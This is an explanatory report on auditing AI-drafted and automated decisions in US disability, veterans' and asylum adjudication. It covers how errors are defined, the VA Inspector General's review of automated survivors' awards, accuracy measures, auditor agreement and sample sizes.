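# Auditing AI-Drafted Decisions in High-Volume Benefit and Immigration Adjudication

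## How high-volume decisions are made and where AI drafting enters

Mass adjudication means deciding very large numbers of individual claims under one body of rules, usually in minutes or hours per case. Disability benefits, veterans' compensation, unemployment insurance and asylum all work this way. An official reviews the claimant's evidence, applies the rules, and signs a decision that may settle the claimant's income or right to stay in a country. Agencies have long used software to route and track these cases. Some now also use it to produce an AI draft, which is text or a proposed finding for an official to accept, edit or reject. The draft may be a one-page summary of a medical file or a complete decision with reasons, and the two need very different audits.

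The reviewer is the official who checks the draft and signs the decision. An auditor is a different person who checks a sample of decisions, either just before they go out or afterwards. Agencies tend to defend their use of AI by saying that a human makes the final decision. That defence depends on how likely the reviewer is to notice a bad draft, and reviewers often work to a production quota, a number of cases they are required to complete, or rewarded for completing, per day, month or year.

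### A disability claim

The Social Security Administration (SSA) runs the main US disability programmes. Its officials described the process at an April 2026 National Academies workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record*. A claim begins at a field office, where staff check the non-medical requirements, such as work history or income. The file then goes to the Disability Determination Services (DDS) of the claimant's state, where an examiner gathers the medical evidence and works through five questions. Is the claimant earning more than a set amount ($1,690 a month in 2026, or $2,830 for blind claimants)? Do they have a severe impairment that has lasted or should last at least a year, or that is likely to end in death? Does the impairment match or equal an entry in SSA's published list of disabling conditions? If not, can they still do their past work? If they cannot, could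 they adjust to other work, given their age, education and experience?

At the third question, a claimant whose condition is not on the list moves on to the next question rather than being denied. The last two questions depend on "residual functional capacity", the most a person can still do in a work setting, which is a judgement about the whole file. One missing page of a specialist's notes can change that judgement, and the finished decision may still read well.

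SSA asks claimants who treated them and then requests the records itself, through an electronic exchange, an upload portal, post or fax. *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* (Robles, 2026) quotes an agency official who said the electronic route now delivers complete, structured records in seconds or minutes. Some of those records may contain AI-generated text, so an examiner who uses an AI summary could be reading a summary of a note that another model wrote. SSA sponsored the National Academies workshop to learn how AI in clinics affects the records it receives.

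Normally the state examiner decides together with a medical or psychological consultant. In *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program*, Ortis (2026), SSA's chief of disability adjudication, credited Disability Examiner Decisional Authority with more than 150,000 expedited cases since 2025. Where an examiner decides alone, the process has already lost a second reviewer before any AI draft arrives.

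A claimant who loses can ask the state agency to reconsider, then request a hearing before a federal administrative law judge, then appeal to SSA's Appeals Council. Dubin describes the initial application and these three appeals as the four stages of the agency's process. After that, the claimant can go to federal court.

At the hearing stage, a regulation reproduced in J. J. Keller's *The decision of an administrative law judge* (2026) requires the judge to issue a written decision with findings of fact and reasons. Staff decision writers often draft it from the judge's instructions, and the judge then edits and signs. A Social Security Administration manual (2026) says these instructions must cover, among other things, how consistent and well supported each medical opinion is, whether the claimant's account is consistent, and which occupations the claimant could still do, with job numbers.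 Writers have had templates in the case system since at least 2017 (Social Security Administration, 2017). A 2025 Social Security Administration bulletin, *Administrative Law Judge Unavailable to Issue Decision*, gave judges more room to have their office's chief judge sign for them when they were away. Judges were signing decisions written by others well before generative AI, so reviewing an AI draft would be familiar work, though with a new kind of drafter.

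### An asylum claim

Much of the evidence in an asylum claim is often the claimant's own account, which an official records in an interview transcript. In the UK, a Home Office caseworker must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding, a minister told Parliament in April 2026 (Norris 2026, *Asylum*). Home Office staff also run regular quality checks on interviews and decisions. A refused claimant with a right of appeal can appeal to a body outside the Home Office. In the US, people facing removal make their asylum claim to an immigration judge. The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), part of the Justice Department, runs the immigration courts, and the first appeal goes to a board within EOIR.

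Because the claim depends so heavily on the transcript, a summary of the transcript can directly affect the decision. If the summary omits the date of an arrest, the claimant may look evasive even though the transcript includes the date.

### How many decisions

The Social Security Administration (SSA) completed 2.361 million initial disability claims in fiscal 2025, according to its *FY 2025 Actual Performance*. SSA plans for each staff member to do more over the next two years, according to its budget document, *Limitation on Administrative Expenses*.

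| | FY2025 actual | FY2026 planned | FY2027 planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial claims completed | 2,361,000 | 2,258,000 | 2,571,000 |
| Reconsiderations completed | 605,000 | 712,000 | 744,000 |
| Hearings completed | 395,000 | 425,000 | 534,000 |
| State agency cases per workyear | 276 | 312 | 332 |
| Hearing cases per workyear | 83 | 100 | 121 |

If a workyear (one person's full-time year) is 2,080 paid hours, SSA had about 25 staff hours for each hearing case in 2025 and would have about 17 in 2027. For state agency cases, the figure would fall from 7.5 hours to 6.3. Staff spend only part of that time reading the file.

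Fewer judges are already handling more cases. Chronicle Legal, a vendor that compiles SSA's public files, counted 1,000 active judges in the year to July 2026, down from 1,123 a year earlier, while the cases they disposed of rose from 390,638 to 425,438. The average rose from 348 cases per judge to about 425, which fits fairly well with Ortis's claim that judges complete nearly 20 percent more cases a day.

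The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) works on a similar scale. It completed a record 3 million compensation and pension claims in fiscal 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. By 1 June, it had processed more than 2 million disability claims for fiscal 2026, according to Traders Union's *U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs tops 2 million disability claims processed*, which repeats VA's own news service. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), put compensation at over $195 billion for 6.9 million veterans and their families.

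Kocher's *AI Comes to Immigration Court* reports 3.5 million pending cases in the US immigration courts in 2025. That figure is a backlog, so it isn't comparable to the yearly totals above. For the UK, Norris did not say how many asylum claims the Home Office's new summary tool would be used on. An auditor needs that number to convert an error rate for the summaries into a number of people affected.

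### Degrees of drafting

Software can do very little of the drafting or all of it. Each step down this table gives the reviewer something more finished.

| Degree | What the reviewer receives | A fault that is easy to miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting evidence | Pages, dates and diagnoses from the file | A record the software passed over | SSA's IMAGEN; VA's Automated Decision Support |
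| Summarising evidence | A short account of a long file | An omission that shows only against the original | UK Asylum Case Summarisation; IMAGEN in part |
| Drafting questions | Questions for the claimant | A question nobody asked, so no answer reaches the file | SSA's conversational agents for claim intake |
| Drafting reasons | Text that justifies a result | Fluent reasons that cite absent evidence or skip contrary evidence | SSA's decision-rationale initiative |
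| Writing and issuing the decision | Possibly nothing, as there may be no reviewer | Any of the above | VA's automated survivors' claims |

The Social Security Administration (SSA) describes IMAGEN, short for Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation, as software that summarises medical evidence and links to the underlying record. SSA wants it to cover more types of medical information and be used by more staff. The links let an examiner open the page behind a statement, but they help much less with omissions, because nothing links to a page that the software left out. SSA has also turned medical files into searchable text, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026), and it has a separate tool that speeds up matching claimants to jobs, which bears on the last two of the five questions.

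VA's Automated Decision Support is harder to classify. It uses machine learning to retrieve information for claims processors. Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, told a House committee in April 2026 that the AI "does not make any decisions and will not deny a claim", according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). Devlin also said that the software works out, for example, whether a Navy veteran served within 12 nautical miles of certain areas, and shows employees on screen when this element of the claim "has been satisfied". Marking a legal element as satisfied goes beyond retrieval because it proposes a finding, and a missing mark may count against the veteran even though the employee can still look for the evidence. Devlin estimated that VA updates the system every six to eight weeks, so a year's decisions are made using roughly six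 to nine versions of it.

VA intends to go further. Thomas reported that it expects generative AI to be capable of document intake, classification and "preliminary adjudication". The department listed 367 uses of AI of all kinds in December 2025, up from 40 in 2023, but most of the 28 for benefits processing had not yet gone live. GAO describes VA's automated decisions on survivors' claims as automation and does not suggest that generative AI wrote them.

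Some members of Congress say the drafts are already causing problems. Representative Nikki Budzinski said at a July 2026 hearing that VA's automation and AI pilots "often produce incorrect information", FedScoop reported. In April, Representative Maxine Dexter put on the record a claim that, in Dexter's account, referred to Google when discussing a veteran's employability and then quoted language that looked AI-generated. These are accusations from critics of the programme, who give no error rate. If the language in Dexter's example was AI-generated, it would mean that AI text can reach a decision without an official drafting tool.

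The UK tool is the clearest case of a generative AI summary in live use. Asylum Case Summarisation became operational on 27 April 2026, after pilots. It uses a large language model to condense interview transcripts, and Norris said that caseworkers cannot use it to decide a claim. Norris was answering a parliamentary question specifically about how the Home Office keeps incomplete or inaccurate summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris described no screening of the summaries, and pointed instead to the caseworker's duty to read everything and to existing quality checks. Norris added that arrangements for evaluating the tool and gathering feedback on it were still being set out.

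Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* treats "creating summaries" and "producing documents" as everyday administrative tasks outside the decision-making process. The department's programme tools, which use machine learning and fixed rules, can flag simple low-risk files and recommend options, but they do not refuse applications or recommend refusal. These tools have assessed more than 7 million applications. The department discloses less about generative AI. It says that staff are experimenting with public tools and that internal guidelines govern the use of generative AI in processing applications. Classing "producing documents" as administrative is the weak point, because the text of a refusal letter is the statement of reasons. The label does little to protect applicants, as a Canadian refusal containing invented job duties has shown.

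The US immigration courts have a policy on generative AI but have announced no drafting system. Kocher reports that a 2025 memo from the acting director of EOIR, Sirce Owen, neither banned generative AI in the courts' proceedings nor required anyone to disclose its use. Lawyers who file invented citations face discipline, and adjudicators "should also be vigilant" that their decisions do not rest on such citations. Kocher fears that judges will use AI to speed up rejections, though the memo does not show that they will. Without a disclosure rule, auditors may have no list of AI-assisted decisions from which to draw a sample.

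### Drafted reasons at Social Security

The Social Security Administration's 2027 budget describes the closest thing to an announced system for writing disability decisions. The agency plans to use AI, under the name Generative Technology Decision Content Generation, "to support the creation of written decision rationales for disability claims". It cites backlogs and staff attrition as the reasons and promises "policy-compliant, evidence-cited decisions". The budget does not specify whether the rationales are for decisions by state examiners or by judges, or whether anyone is using the software yet.

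Other evidence does not establish whether AI drafts the reasons in hearing decisions. Hearing offices have generative AI for transcripts, which SSA was rolling out nationally in March 2025, according to Mesquite Local News' *Updates Improve Transcript Accuracy and Provide Ongoing Savings* (2025). In October 2026 SSA redesigned the documents for some fully favourable hearing decisions, but Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Redesigns Fully Favorable Disability Hearing Decisions* (2026) does not mention AI, and the redesign does not show that AI writes the text. Anonymous commenters on socsecnews' blog post *Future Of AI At Social Security* (2026), some of them apparently SSA staff, contradicted one another in May. One wrote that nothing yet summarised medical evidence at the hearing level. Another wrote that trial versions of summary and decision-support tools were in use and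 would spread within the year. The fairest reading is that AI-drafted reasons are a plan with official backing, but their use in hearing decisions remains unconfirmed.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) now calls AI "super intelligence." According to its web page *Super intelligence at Social Security*, the agency has used the technology for more than 20 years, so the term evidently covers some quite ordinary software. The public inventory on its website mixes current and planned uses.

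There is very little public evidence on how well decisions drafted entirely by generative AI turn out. SSA's budget gives no test results for the rationale initiative, VA's "preliminary adjudication" is a forecast, and the UK tool writes summaries. Measured results mostly concern rule-based automation, partial drafts or people working unaided, so applying any of them to a whole decision requires justification. Results for the newest commercial models may not apply either, since one commenter on socsecnews likened the chatbot that SSA staff have to an older version of ChatGPT.

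### Three separate checks

"A human checks it" can mean the reviewer's own check, quality assurance or an appeal. The reviewer should check every case before the decision goes out, but also has to keep up output. Quality assurance is the agency's standing programme for checking decisions, reporting accuracy and feeding results back. Someone other than the reviewer does this checking, usually on a sample. An appeal puts the case before a new decision-maker, but only when the claimant loses and decides to challenge the decision, so appeals rarely catch benefits granted in error.

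Most initial SSA decisions never reach a judge on appeal. In fiscal 2025, the agency completed roughly one reconsideration for every four initial claims and one hearing for every six, though these totals don't track the same claimants through each stage.

A quality-assurance score also doesn't measure how well reviewers catch errors in drafts. VA reported accuracy of over 94 percent in March 2026, counting each issue in a claim separately. Suppose 6 percent of findings are wrong when they leave the agency. That could mean that 6 percent were wrong in the drafts and reviewers caught none of the errors, or that 30 percent were wrong and reviewers caught four in five. Distinguishing these cases requires the catch rate, which is the share of wrong drafts that reviewers correct before the decision is issued. Calculating it requires the original drafts as well as the final decisions.

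Software can also check drafts. An inventory entry from the Social Security Administration (SSA, 2024) describes Insight, which analyses the text of hearing and appeals decisions and alerts adjudicators to possible quality problems. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes a project in which SSA has since sought to flag possible issues in decision rationales. Such alerts may well help a reviewer, but they are part of the reviewer's own check, because the reviewer must still decide, under the same time pressure, whether to act on them.

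### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Rubber-stamping is signing drafts without the examination that the signature is supposed to certify. The two often occur together, but an examiner can work hard and still have automation bias. For example, after reading in a machine's summary that a claimant can lift 20 pounds, the examiner may open the doctor's ambiguous note and take it to mean the same, whereas a rubber-stamper would never open the note. Rubber-stamping can also happen without a machine, as when a tired judge signs a staff writer's draft without examining the case. Extra time might stop rubber-stamping but leave a biased examiner just as confident as before.

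Production quotas make both more tempting. One of the anonymous commenters on socsecnews argued that AI saves staff a lot of time only if they don't check its results. That is an opinion, and a summary can save even a careful reader some time by showing where to look first. But a UK caseworker who follows the rule that Norris described still has to read the whole transcript, so any large saving would have to come from reading less of it.

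## Deciding what counts as an error

Auditors have to decide what counts as an error before they can measure how many bad decisions get past a reviewer. An outcome error occurs when the agency wrongly grants or refuses a benefit or status, or sets a benefit at the wrong level. A reasoning error occurs when the agency ignores, misstates or invents evidence or law in its stated grounds for a decision, even if the result is right. A procedural error occurs when the agency fails to follow a required step or give required notice, for example by leaving the right to appeal out of a refusal letter.

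One decision can contain more than one type of error. In WFDD's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026), a disability attorney, Claire Hillan Sosa, described a veteran whose hypertension (high blood pressure) VA had accepted as caused by military service. The death certificate listed the cause of death as pulmonary hypertension, a different condition. VA's automated system treated the two as the same and granted the family's claim. Misreading the evidence was a reasoning error, and the unsupported grant was an outcome error. If the file had also held a doctor's letter tying the death to military service, the grant would have been right and only the reasoning wrong. An auditor would still want to know about the misreading, because it could produce a wrong result in another file.

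### Right or defensible

An auditor can check whether a decision is right by deciding the case afresh and comparing the results. Another test is whether a competent official could have reached the decision on the same evidence, which is close to asking whether it would survive an appeal. The second test produces higher accuracy scores because the auditor has to accept reasonable judgements he or she disagrees with.

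The Social Security Administration (SSA) applies something like the second test when its federal reviewers check state disability decisions. Its *Substitution of Judgment (SOJ) in the Quality Review Process* (2025) gives an example. A state medical consultant finds that a claimant can lift 20 pounds occasionally and 10 pounds frequently, which leads to an award. A federal medical contractor reads the same complete file and arrives at 50 and 25 pounds, which would lead to a denial. The federal reviewer must affirm the award unless the contractor can point to overlooked evidence or a misapplied policy. In a second example, two officials match the same shop job to different cashier entries in a list of occupations, and the award again stands. Both examples favour the claimant, but the same rule would apply to a denial where the auditor would have awarded benefits.

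There is a good case for this rule, because deciding how much a person can still lift takes judgement. If auditors could overturn every close call, the score would mostly measure whose judgement the agency prefers. But under this rule, two officials can give opposite answers on the same file and both count as accurate. AI drafts could make this worse. If the drafts gave the higher lifting capacity in every close case, each denial might be defensible on its own while claimants as a group lost out. Auditors who use the defensibility test therefore also need to compare award rates with and without the software.

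The Social Security Administration's classes of error also centre on results. Under its *Quality Review Process* (2025), a Group I deficiency could reverse the decision, a Group II deficiency could change the period of disability, and a "technical corrective action" covers procedural faults that do neither. There is no separate class for bad reasoning. If the rationale is inadequate or missing but the result is correct, the federal reviewer writes a proper rationale and does not return the case. Reviewers can cite a decision for misrepresenting the evidence only if the fault also meets the criteria for a Group I or Group II deficiency. An AI draft with invented reasons but a correct result could therefore leave the accuracy rate unchanged.

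The measured accuracy of a set of decisions depends on what counts as an error. Suppose an auditor reads 100 decisions and would have decided 14 of them differently, but accepts that 9 of the 14 are reasonable. Accuracy is 86 percent if every disagreement counts as an error and 95 percent if only the unreasonable decisions do. Suppose also that 10 of the other 86 decisions reach the right result for reasons that misstate the file. If those count as errors too, the scores fall to 76 and 85 percent.

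The Department of Veterans Affairs' *FY 2006 Performance and Accountability Report* gives two accuracy scores for the same 6,458 cases, 88 percent for entitlement and 92 percent for documentation and notification. If a decision had needed to pass both checks to count as accurate, the score would have been between 80 and 88 percent, depending on how many cases had both kinds of error.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommends in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) that agencies consider both approaches, reviewing how decisions would probably fare on appeal and, separately, how adjudicators reasoned. It also advises against basing standards on appeal rulings alone, since appealed cases may not be typical.

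### The survivors' claims review

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) shows how much depends on the definition of an error. The review, by VA's internal watchdog, covered claims for a monthly payment to the families of veterans who died from a condition linked to their service. VA's software extracts data from documents such as the death certificate and applies fixed rules. If a claim meets all the rules, the software writes the decision, authorises payment and produces the letter. It sends staff any claim it cannot grant.

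This automation is rule-based and uses no generative AI. No one reviews its output, so the findings don't show how well people catch errors in drafts. GovCIO Media reported Devlin's assurance to Congress that "our people are making the decisions", but that is not true of these awards.

The software made 8,488 awards between September 2023 and August 2024, and the auditors estimated that 8,119 of them fell within their scope. They sampled 80 claims in which hypertension was a cause of death, because early tests had suggested more errors there, and 80 with other causes. They checked each decision against the law and VA's manual. Hypertension claims made up only about one in eight awards, so the auditors weighted the results to keep those claims from counting too heavily.

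| What counts as an error | Sampled decisions with the fault (of 160) | Estimated share of all decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong payment | 9 | 95% |
| Internal code sheet in the wrong order | 134 | 20% |
| Letter omits findings in the claimant's favour | 145 | 12% |
| Decision lacks the long explanation then required | 159 | Under 1% |
| Decision does not list the evidence properly | 160 | 0% |

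The software was about 95 percent accurate or 0 percent accurate, depending on the row. Leaving out findings in the claimant's favour is also a much more serious fault than putting entries in the wrong order on an internal code sheet. Those findings generally bind VA in later decisions, so omitting them could hurt a survivor in a future dispute.

The VA Office of Inspector General's summary figure of at least 8,000 decisions or letters with a legal or procedural deficiency combines all of these. The office found that the evidence supported most of the awards, so most families were owed the benefit but received a deficient explanation of it. WFDD nonetheless drew roughly on the summary figure for its headline about a glitch that "ruined" 98 percent of claims.

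By contrast, a reader could easily underestimate the rate of wrong payments. The auditors reported that "at least 2 percent" of decisions led to improper payments, which is the bottom of their range. Their best estimate was 418 decisions, or about 5 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 124 to 713. Likewise, the reported $2.7 million in improper payments is a lower limit, and the best estimate was $6.7 million. Both sums include underpayments. The auditors had reason to be cautious because their sample contained only nine errors that led to improper payments, but the true rate is probably higher than 2 percent.

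An agency can also lower its error count by changing the rule that defines an error. VA's manual required a long explanation in each decision, and at least 7,900 automated decisions lacked one. VA removed the requirement in March 2025, the month the auditors first briefed officials. VA staff said that human claims processors had often used a shorter explanation too. The auditors sampled no claims decided by people, so their review does not show whether the software did worse than staff would have.

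#### The checklist and VA's objections

VA was already reviewing the quality of these decisions, but its checklist for automated claims covered only whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and been right to grant the claim. The checklist for claims decided by staff also covered the evidence summary and other legal and procedural requirements. This difference helps explain why a fault in every sampled decision could persist. A VA analyst had reported in April 2020 that the decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, and VA closed the report that month without fixing the problem.

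VA objected that the two checklists should not have to match, because the one for staff looks for "human variance that does not exist" in a rule-based system. The VA Office of Inspector General replied that it wanted equal scrutiny, not necessarily identical checklists. VA is right that variance matters, since once an auditor knows that a fixed rule omits the evidence list, checking another hundred decisions for the same omission adds little. That justifies checking fewer decisions, but not leaving the evidence list off the checklist. VA's argument is weaker still for generative AI, which can handle two similar files differently.

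VA also maintained that its automated decisions met all legal requirements, since the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and does not specify which document must contain them. The auditors' answer is stronger, because the letters' "Findings of Facts" section typically referred survivors to a generic attachment about the legal criteria, which contained nothing about what VA found in their case. VA's own staff had agreed with this finding in May 2025.

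Finally, VA questioned how the auditors had concluded that hypertension claims were more prone to error. The auditors replied that they had never concluded this and had oversampled those claims to test an early suspicion. VA was right, though, that a comparison would have been useful. The published totals allow a rough one, because the weighted estimate of 418 is consistent with five payment errors in the hypertension sample and four in the other. Those error rates, 6 percent and 5 percent, are far too close to show a difference in samples of 80 each.

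VA agreed to revise the checklist, and the VA Office of Inspector General closed that recommendation on 8 July 2026. The office's recommendation to fix the automation is still open. A check of 20 newer decisions, from September and October 2025, found similar errors.

### Counting issues or claims

A veteran may claim for several conditions at once, such as a bad knee and hearing loss, and VA decides each as a separate "issue". GAO's *Veterans' Disability Benefits* (2014) gives the example of a claim with five issues, one of them decided wrongly, which is 80 percent accurate when counted by issue and 0 percent when counted by claim.

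VA's figure of about 94 percent is per issue. At the April 2026 hearing, Representative Tim Kennedy pointed out that the per-claim figure was 83.31 percent, according to Government Executive. In a letter to VA's secretary, Cohen (2026), also a member of Congress, cited 81.73 percent for the three months to the end of February, and The War Horse, a military news outlet, reported 84 percent in May. VA and its critics disagree about whether errors are rising, and the dispute is harder to settle because they often quote different rates. The American Legion (2026) reported "claims processing accuracy" of above 94 percent, which a reader could easily take to mean that 94 claims in 100 had no errors.

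If each issue had a 94 percent chance of being right and errors were independent, about 27 percent of claims with five issues would contain at least one error (1 − 0.94⁵). Even at VA's target of 98 percent per issue, about one in ten would.

Errors are not independent, though. An official who overlooks a hospital record may misjudge every condition mentioned in it, and one wrong date can affect several awards. Errors are therefore concentrated in fewer claims, so the share of five-issue claims without an error should be above 73 percent.

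VA's actual per-claim rate is higher than 73 percent, but clustering may not be the main reason. The average claim had 4.9 issues in fiscal 2013, according to GAO, but many claims have fewer. A claim with three issues would be free of error 83 percent of the time even if errors were independent. VA also counted errors differently for the two rates. If it rated a condition at 10 percent disability instead of 20 percent but the veteran's overall payment stayed the same, the error counted in the per-issue rate but not in the per-claim rate. Up to 6.9 percent of the claims VA reviewed in fiscal 2013 had errors that did not immediately affect payment, and counting them all would have lowered per-claim accuracy by about 2 points. VA has since followed GAO's recommendation to explain the two rates publicly.

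Sandra Flint, a senior VA benefits official, defended the per-issue rate at the April hearing. She said it shows VA where the problems are, whereas in a per-claim score "if you get one wrong, the whole thing is wrong". That is a good reason for managers to use it, but a veteran receives a decision on a whole claim and may have to appeal over a single wrong issue. The choice of rate also affects how large a decline looks. An archived Veterans Benefits Administration page gave 12-month rates of 96.04 percent per issue and 91.02 percent per claim. The per-issue rate has since fallen by about 2 points and the per-claim rate by nearly 8.

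Auditors of AI drafts should report both rates. When every issue in a claim relies on the same summary, one omission can cause errors in all of them, so auditors need both rates to tell whether errors are spread across many claims or concentrated in a few.

### When auditors disagree

Auditors make mistakes too. An earlier VA Office of Inspector General review of human work found that VA's quality reviewers had missed errors in about 35 percent of their reviews. An audit should therefore have two people check some of the same decisions separately and measure how often they agree.

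Simple agreement can be misleading when errors are rare, because two auditors who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time whether or not they read carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the auditors' actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each of them finds an error. In this invented example, two auditors check the same 100 decisions.

| | Auditor B: error | Auditor B: no error | Total |
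|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A: error | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Auditor A: no error | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 13 | 87 | 100 |

The two auditors agree on 88 of the 100 decisions. By chance alone, both would find an error 0.15 × 0.13 = 2 percent of the time and both would find none 0.85 × 0.87 = 74 percent of the time, for a total of 76 percent. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.88 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76) = 0.5. These auditors are therefore about halfway between chance agreement (0) and perfect agreement (1).

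Auditors A and B would report similar overall accuracy, 85 and 87 percent, but they agree on only 8 of the 20 decisions that either of them marked as wrong. Accuracy is 92 percent if the agency counts only the errors that both auditors found, and 80 percent if it counts every error that either found.

Kappa depends on how common errors are, so auditors should publish the full table with it. If every decision has the same fault, as with the evidence lists in the survivors' claims, and both auditors spot it every time, their chance agreement is 100 percent and the formula divides zero by zero. For a graded scale, such as the five-point quality score that the UK Home Office uses for asylum decisions, a weighted version of kappa treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

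VA used to test consistency by having 300 to 500 claims processors each decide the same full claim, which took about four hours. GAO reported that VA later relied mainly on questionnaires with a short scenario and at most ten multiple-choice questions. These take much less time, and about 3,000 staff took one of them. But they are a poor test of whether someone would notice a missing page in a long file.

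When two auditors disagree, they should record their original answers before discussing the case, so that the discussion can't inflate the kappa. Then they should find out why they disagreed. If one of them missed a document, they can correct the result. If they read an unclear rule differently, the agency needs to clarify the rule and recheck the decisions already scored under it. If they agree on the facts and the rule but weigh the evidence differently, SSA might call the decision defensible, and the audit should report it separately.

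A third auditor can settle the remaining disagreements, preferably without seeing the first two answers. The VA Office of Inspector General found that senior reviewers in VA's national accuracy programme looked only at the faults the first reviewer had found, so they missed others. The third auditor should also not answer to the managers whose scores are at stake. The Inspector General estimated that VA's regional managers wrongly overturned errors in about half of the reviews that staff contested, and each reversal raised an employee's accuracy score. SSA has a useful rule for the written record. When a federal reviewer rejects a medical contractor's assessment, the assessment stays in the file and the reviewer must explain the rejection.

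### A checklist for AI drafts

Agencies wrote most of their checklists for human mistakes, such as a missed form or a miscalculated date. AI drafts can fail in ways that those checklists cover poorly. VA's Automated Decision Support gives some indication of this, although it gathers evidence for staff and does not write decisions. According to The War Horse, a 2023 Inspector General report found that the system had "identified false evidence, and missed relevant information". VA has since improved the system, and the Inspector General accepted the changes in December 2025.

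The items below are proposals, and no agency has published a test of them.

| Fault in the draft | Why an older checklist may miss it | Proposed item |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted evidence | The auditor checks that an evidence list exists, without comparing it with the file | List the documents that bear on each issue before opening the draft. Does the draft deal with each one, including those against its conclusion? |
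| Invented facts | The sentence is specific and fits the story | Find the page behind every fact that the result depends on. Does the page support it? |
| Text from another file | The name at the top is correct | Do the dates, conditions, jobs and family details in every paragraph belong to this claimant? |
| Repealed authority | The citation is real and correctly formatted | Was each rule in force on the date that governs this claim, and does it support the point? |

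Whether an auditor lists the evidence in the file before or after reading the draft matters most for omissions, because an auditor who reads a fluent draft first will tend to look for the documents it mentions. Listing the evidence first takes longer, so an agency might do it for only part of the sample. Links from the draft to the file can't replace that list.

SSA reviewers can already cite a decision for relying on another person's evidence, which is a starting point for handling text from another file. But an AI draft could contain a stray sentence about someone else's job without relying on it. The auditor should record that as a reasoning error even if the result is right, because a letter may also have disclosed a stranger's private details.

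Reliance on a repealed rule can be hard to spot because the rule was once correct. A draft produced in April 2025 could have followed VA's requirement for a long explanation, which had ended the month before. Checking the date also matters because an older rule may still properly apply to an older claim.

For each fault, the auditor should record separately whether it changed the result, whether it made the stated reasons wrong and whether it broke a procedural rule. Anyone can then recalculate the accuracy rate under a different definition of error. The auditor should also record whether the fault was already in the AI draft or the reviewer introduced it while editing. ACUS advises agencies to keep a record of everyone who helped evaluate the evidence or write a decision. For an AI draft, that record should include the software version and the draft's original text.

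## Drawing a sample that can find the errors

Once auditors have decided what counts as an error, they must choose which decisions to read. Daniel Ho, David Marcus and Gerald Ray, who studied quality assurance for ACUS, set out the options in The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice*. An agency can draw a random sample, sort decisions into groups and draw from each (a stratified sample), target cases with certain features, or review every case. Checking every case thoroughly would mean doing the agency's work twice. Software can scan every draft for possible faults, but people must still read some of the drafts it passed to learn what it misses.

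### Random or targeted

If every decision has the same chance of selection, the share of errors in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in all decisions. Reviewers find more errors per hour with a targeted sample, which concentrates on decisions that look likely to be wrong, but its error rate applies only to decisions of that kind.

Suppose a risk model flags 1,000 of an agency's 20,000 decisions, and auditors find errors in 150 of the 1,000, or 15 percent. They then read a random sample of the other 19,000 and find errors in 4 percent, which implies about 760 more. The overall error rate is about 4.6 percent, and about five in six errors are in decisions the model ranked as lower risk.

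AI drafting is another reason to keep a random sample. A risk model learns from errors that auditors have recorded, most of which were made by people. If a new drafting tool starts inventing job duties, the risk model has no examples of that error and may rank those drafts as safe.

### How many decisions to read

For a random sample, the number of decisions (n) depends on the error rate the auditor expects (p) and the margin of error he or she will accept (e):

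n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

The 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence, meaning that about 95 in 100 such samples would give a range containing the true rate. To estimate an error rate of about 5 percent to within 2 percentage points, an auditor needs about 456 decisions (1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02²). Estimating it to within 1 point takes four times as many.

The sample size needed hardly depends on how many decisions an agency makes. The same precision would take about 433 decisions for VA's 8,488 automated survivors' awards and 456 for SSA's 2.361 million initial claims. So reading only a tiny fraction of the decisions is not a serious weakness in an audit, provided the auditors choose them at random.

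A sample with no errors only puts an upper limit on the likely error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of reading n decisions without finding an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. An auditor who finds no invented evidence in 100 drafts can therefore rule out only rates above about 3 percent. Even 300 drafts with no invented evidence would be compatible with a rate of 1 percent, which across SSA's initial claims would mean about 23,600 decisions with invented evidence a year.

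Comparing two groups takes far more reading. Suppose an agency wants to know whether errors rose from 4 percent to 6 percent after it introduced AI drafts. The number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 0.84 gives the auditor an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The answer is about 1,860 decisions in each group. At two hours per file, reviewing both groups would take one person about three and a half years. With only 200 in each group, the auditor would detect the difference about 15 percent of the time, so a report of "no significant difference" would mean very little. Detecting a rise from 4 to 8 percent takes only about 550 decisions per group.

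### Dividing the sample into groups

A random sample may contain too few of the cases that worry the auditor most. Suppose 9,000 of an agency's 10,000 decisions are routine, with errors in 4 percent, and 1,000 are complex, with errors in 20 percent. The overall error rate is 5.6 percent. An auditor who can read 400 decisions could sample the two groups in proportion to their size or take 200 from each.

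| | Proportional | Equal |
|---|---|---|
| Routine and complex decisions read | 360 and 40 | 200 and 200 |
| Margin for complex decisions | ±12 points | ±6 points |
| Margin for all decisions, after weighting | ±2.2 points | ±2.5 points |
| Overall error rate if the auditor forgets to weight | 5.6% | 12% |

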